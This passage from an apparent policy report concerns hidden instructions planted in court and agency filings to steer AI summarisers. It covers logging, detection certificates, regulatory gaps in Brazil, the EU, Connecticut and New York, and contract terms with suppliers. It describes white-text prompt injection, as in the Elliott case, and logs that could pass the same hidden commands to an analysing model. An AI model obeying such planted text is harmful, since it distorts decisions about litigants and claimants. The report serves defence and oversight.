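CNJ advises courts to record a detection both in a technical log and in a clear, objective certificate in the case file. It suggests that the certificate include the document's identifier, the kind of content (such as invisible text or unusual metadata), what the AI system did with it, the date and time, and the versions of the model and the court's instructions. The certificate covers only the detection, and the judge decides whether it has any consequences.

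CNJ reasons that separating suspicious text is useful mainly when the judge and the parties know about it. The opposing party can then check its own software, which may have read the same document, and argue about any ruling that relied on that document. The filer also needs to be told, because the text may have an innocent explanation, such as a borrowed template or a scanner's text layer.

Unless police want to look for accomplices first, the court loses little by notifying the parties, even if this warns the attacker. The court has already preserved the file, so the filer can't remove the hidden text. Under the CNJ's advice, the parties to the STJ's 40 confirmed cases should learn of the hidden text, as the judges in charge did.

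The CNJ calls for a certificate when the AI system makes a detection and does not require a person to confirm the detection first. About two-thirds of the flags in the STJ's search turned out to be wrong, so a court that certified every alert would put many false suspicions on the record. It would be better for a clerk to check the page before the court issues a certificate. The parties also need to see the exact words that were flagged, which the court can quote in an attachment that its retrieval software doesn't search.

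### What detailed logs cost

The logs would take up little storage. Staff used STJ Logos over 90,000 times in its first three months, a rate of about 360,000 uses a year. If each use involved 300 pages at 2,000 characters a page, the text would take up about 216 gigabytes a year, which fits on a laptop. The log needs only hashes of the original files, because the court already stores the files themselves.

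The risk to confidentiality is more serious. A complete log puts diagnoses, sealed testimony and bank details from thousands of files in one place, so an attacker who gains access to it can read them without having to steer an assistant. A judge's logged prompts may reveal what she was considering before she decided. The log also contains every hidden command that reached the model, so security staff who ask a model to analyse it may expose that model to the same attack.

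An agency can reduce these risks by splitting the log into two parts. The ordinary part holds hashes, versions, times and alerts. The full text goes into an encrypted archive that two people have to open together, and the agency deletes the text once nobody can appeal the decision. The ordinary part would be enough to show that the claimant's PDF was in the March prompt, but the agency would need the archive to rerun the model.

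The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires institutions that use high-risk systems to keep automatically generated logs for at least six months. That minimum can be too short. The November review came eight months after the March summary, so an agency that kept its logs for only six months would have deleted the evidence before anyone had reason to look for it.

Brazil's rules create a similar conflict between privacy and investigation. Conselho Nacional de Justiça's *Resolução Nº 615, de 11 de março de 2025* (2025), the main regulation on AI in the country's courts, requires contracted systems to offer the option of not storing prompts or of deleting them. This protects litigants from the supplier, but a court that uses the option and keeps no copy of the prompts has no record of them to investigate. The court can meet both aims by storing the prompts itself and having the supplier delete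 them. This doesn't work for judges' private accounts, because only the judge and the chatbot company hold any history of those prompts.

### Why rules on output miss manipulated input

Connecticut's rule on AI in court filings, section 4-9 of its Practice Book, took effect in June 2026. According to Mealey's *Connecticut Courts Require Verification Of AI Output In Filings*, anyone who uses generative AI to create or edit a filing must independently verify all citations, legal authorities and evidence it produced. A filer who doesn't may lose the case by default. The rule does not require the court or its clerk to check filings for compliance.

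Matthew Elliott could have met the verification requirement by checking every citation in his motion and still hidden his instruction in white text. Judge Spader, quoted by Berman, wrote that a framework for catching unreliable output "does not, by its nature, reach a filer who manipulates the input". Spader added that the judges who wrote the rule had hardly imagined such conduct.

The rule still had some relevance, because anyone who signs a filing also certifies good faith and compliance with the rule. Bush and Gray report that Spader concluded that hidden instructions were incompatible with that certification. But a general duty of good faith only lets a judge punish the filer afterwards, and it doesn't protect a law firm whose software has already read the document.

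New York's rule has the same gap. According to LexBlog (2026), Part 161 of the state's court rules has required lawyers since 1 June 2026 to make sure AI-assisted filings contain no fabricated cases or other false information. It does not require them to disclose that they used AI. Jones Walker's lawyers write on Mondaq that most current AI policies cover the AI's answer but not the document it was based on.

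A court rule could require the text that software extracts from a filing to match what a reader sees, with exceptions for searchable scans and descriptions for blind readers. A court could then find a violation without proof of motive. It would still have to screen filings, because the rule is unlikely to deter someone willing to deceive a judge.

### Duties on courts and agencies

Brazil has the most specific rules for courts. Under CNJ's 2025 resolution, a court that wants to use a high-risk system must first set up automatic logs, where technically possible, partly to identify malicious use. If a judge drafts a ruling with generative AI, the court's internal system must record this automatically. Electronic case systems must display which models they use and their versions, which would help an investigator pick the right version for a rerun. The resolution also bans systems whose results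 people cannot review. These provisions do not require courts to keep the full prompt, though a non-binding note recommends more detailed logs.

The EU's AI Act comes closest to imposing a duty to resist manipulated input. As adopted in 2024, it requires high-risk systems to withstand outsiders' attempts to alter their output by exploiting vulnerabilities. It also requires automatic logs, and human oversight by people who know about automation bias. Its high-risk list includes systems that help judges interpret facts and law, help public authorities decide who is eligible for essential benefits, or filter job applications. But the Act exempts some systems that only do preparatory work, and a supplier may argue that summarising a file is preparatory. If regulators accept that, these protections would not cover a task that planted text can easily distort.

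None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The European Union postponed them in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the Act a few days before they were due to start on 2 August 2026. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for stand-alone systems. The postponed duties include logging and human oversight, according to FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation. The law firm Steptoe notes that the Act's transparency duties generally still apply from August 2026. Those mostly concern chatbots and AI-generated content, so they do little to help a claimant find out how an agency reached its decision.

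In April 2025, the White House budget office issued M-25-21, a memorandum on federal agencies' use of AI. It gave agencies a year to adopt minimum practices for AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights. Agencies must test such systems before using them, monitor them, train the staff who operate them and, where appropriate, offer affected people human review and an appeal. The memorandum does not cover courts or state governments, so it does not apply to New York's AI Pro.

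State courts have mostly regulated the people who file documents. New York's courts also have an interim policy on their own use of AI, published with their annual AI report (New York State Unified Court System, 2026). Holland & Hart warns in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, a commentary on the Elliott case, that American courts' approaches to AI-assisted review vary and are not always public, so litigators cannot assume they will know when a model processes a filing.

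| Rule | Who has the duty | Relevance to manipulated input | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNJ Resolution 615/2025 | Brazilian courts | Logs that can reveal malicious use | Adopted in March 2025 |
| CNJ note on hidden commands | Brazilian courts | Detailed logs, screening and certification | Not binding |
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Suppliers and institutions | Resistance to manipulation, logs, oversight | From 2 December 2027 |
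| Memorandum M-25-21 | US federal agencies | Testing, monitoring, human review | Issued in April 2025 |
| Connecticut section 4-9 | People who file documents | Only through general good faith | In effect since June 2026 |
| New York Part 161 | People who file documents | None specific | In effect since 1 June 2026 |

### What an affected person can ask for

Someone who suspects that planted text influenced a decision should first ask whether a model processed the file and at which step. If it did, she can ask for the text the model received, its output and any alerts. These records are more useful than the model's own explanation, which may be plausible but unrelated to what changed the output. The institution may have to black out other people's data, and a court may refuse to release a judge's prompts.

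Brazil's National Council of Justice (CNJ) requires courts to tell people in plain language when they are using AI to provide services. But judges can choose whether to mention AI in their rulings, so a losing party might not learn that a model summarised her evidence. If there are signs that a system has violated fundamental rights, the bar association, prosecutors and other authorised bodies can see its impact assessment and ask the judiciary's AI committee to consider an audit. A litigant would probably have to go through one of these bodies to do either.

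The EU's AI Act gives people the right to an explanation when a high-risk system played a role in a decision with legal or similarly significant effects on them. The explanation must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The Omnibus postponed the definition of high-risk systems on which this right depends, though not the article that grants the right, so it is uncertain whether anyone can use it before December 2027.

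A right to reasons gives people limited protection when a steered model leaves out evidence or favours someone else. If an agency tells a claimant that it found no evidence of her disability in the file, she can point to the doctor's letter. But if planted text harmed her by raising another applicant's ranking, the reasons will be about her own application and may be entirely accurate. A rejected job applicant can ask whether the employer searched the shortlisted CVs for hidden text, but the employer may not have to answer.

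Reconsideration is often the most practical remedy. An official who has not seen the earlier summary should decide again from the original documents, with the hidden text removed and noted. The claimant then does not have to prove that the text caused the first result, which few could do without the agency's logs. If the agency kept no logs, the case for a new decision is stronger, because the claimant is not to blame for the missing evidence.

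Litigants can appeal, but only if they discover the problem in time. In American federal courts, a party can ask a judge to reopen a civil judgment because of the opponent's fraud or misconduct, normally within a year. If nobody finds a hidden command for 18 months, it may be too late to reopen the judgment, which is another reason for a court to certify a detection as soon as it confirms one.

### What to put in the contract

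CNJ recommends that new contracts require suppliers to treat outside documents as untrusted, separate hidden text, keep logs, link each answer to its source and have an incident response plan. It advises courts to update existing contracts gradually so that essential services don't stop. In an article on Mondaq, Jones Walker's lawyers suggest asking each supplier what its software strips from a file, what it flags, and whether it logs those flags where the customer can find them later.

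The contract should explicitly allow the institution to test the system by planting text in copies of its own documents, before it accepts the product and after each major update. A supplier's standard terms may otherwise forbid such tests as attempts to attack the service. Bush and Gray advise asking suppliers how they test for indirect prompt injection. An answer such as "99 percent blocked" means little unless the supplier also discloses the attacks it used, the number of attempts and the results without an attack.

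CNJ's contract requirements set no deadline for a supplier to report an attack. This is a serious omission because only the supplier can detect some data leaks. The contract could require the supplier to send notice and the relevant logs within, say, 72 hours of any confirmed misuse of the customer's data.

Flaws that nobody has exploited are harder to handle, because a detailed warning to customers may also reach attackers. The supplier could instead tell customers to switch off a feature and explain why once the flaw is fixed.

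The supplier should also give notice before it changes or retires a model, and keep the old version available for reruns while people can still appeal decisions made with it. Suppliers may resist, since running an old model for a few customers is expensive. A single court has little leverage over a company such as Google, but a state buying for 100,000 employees has more. A judge who pays for her own subscription normally has to accept the standard terms.
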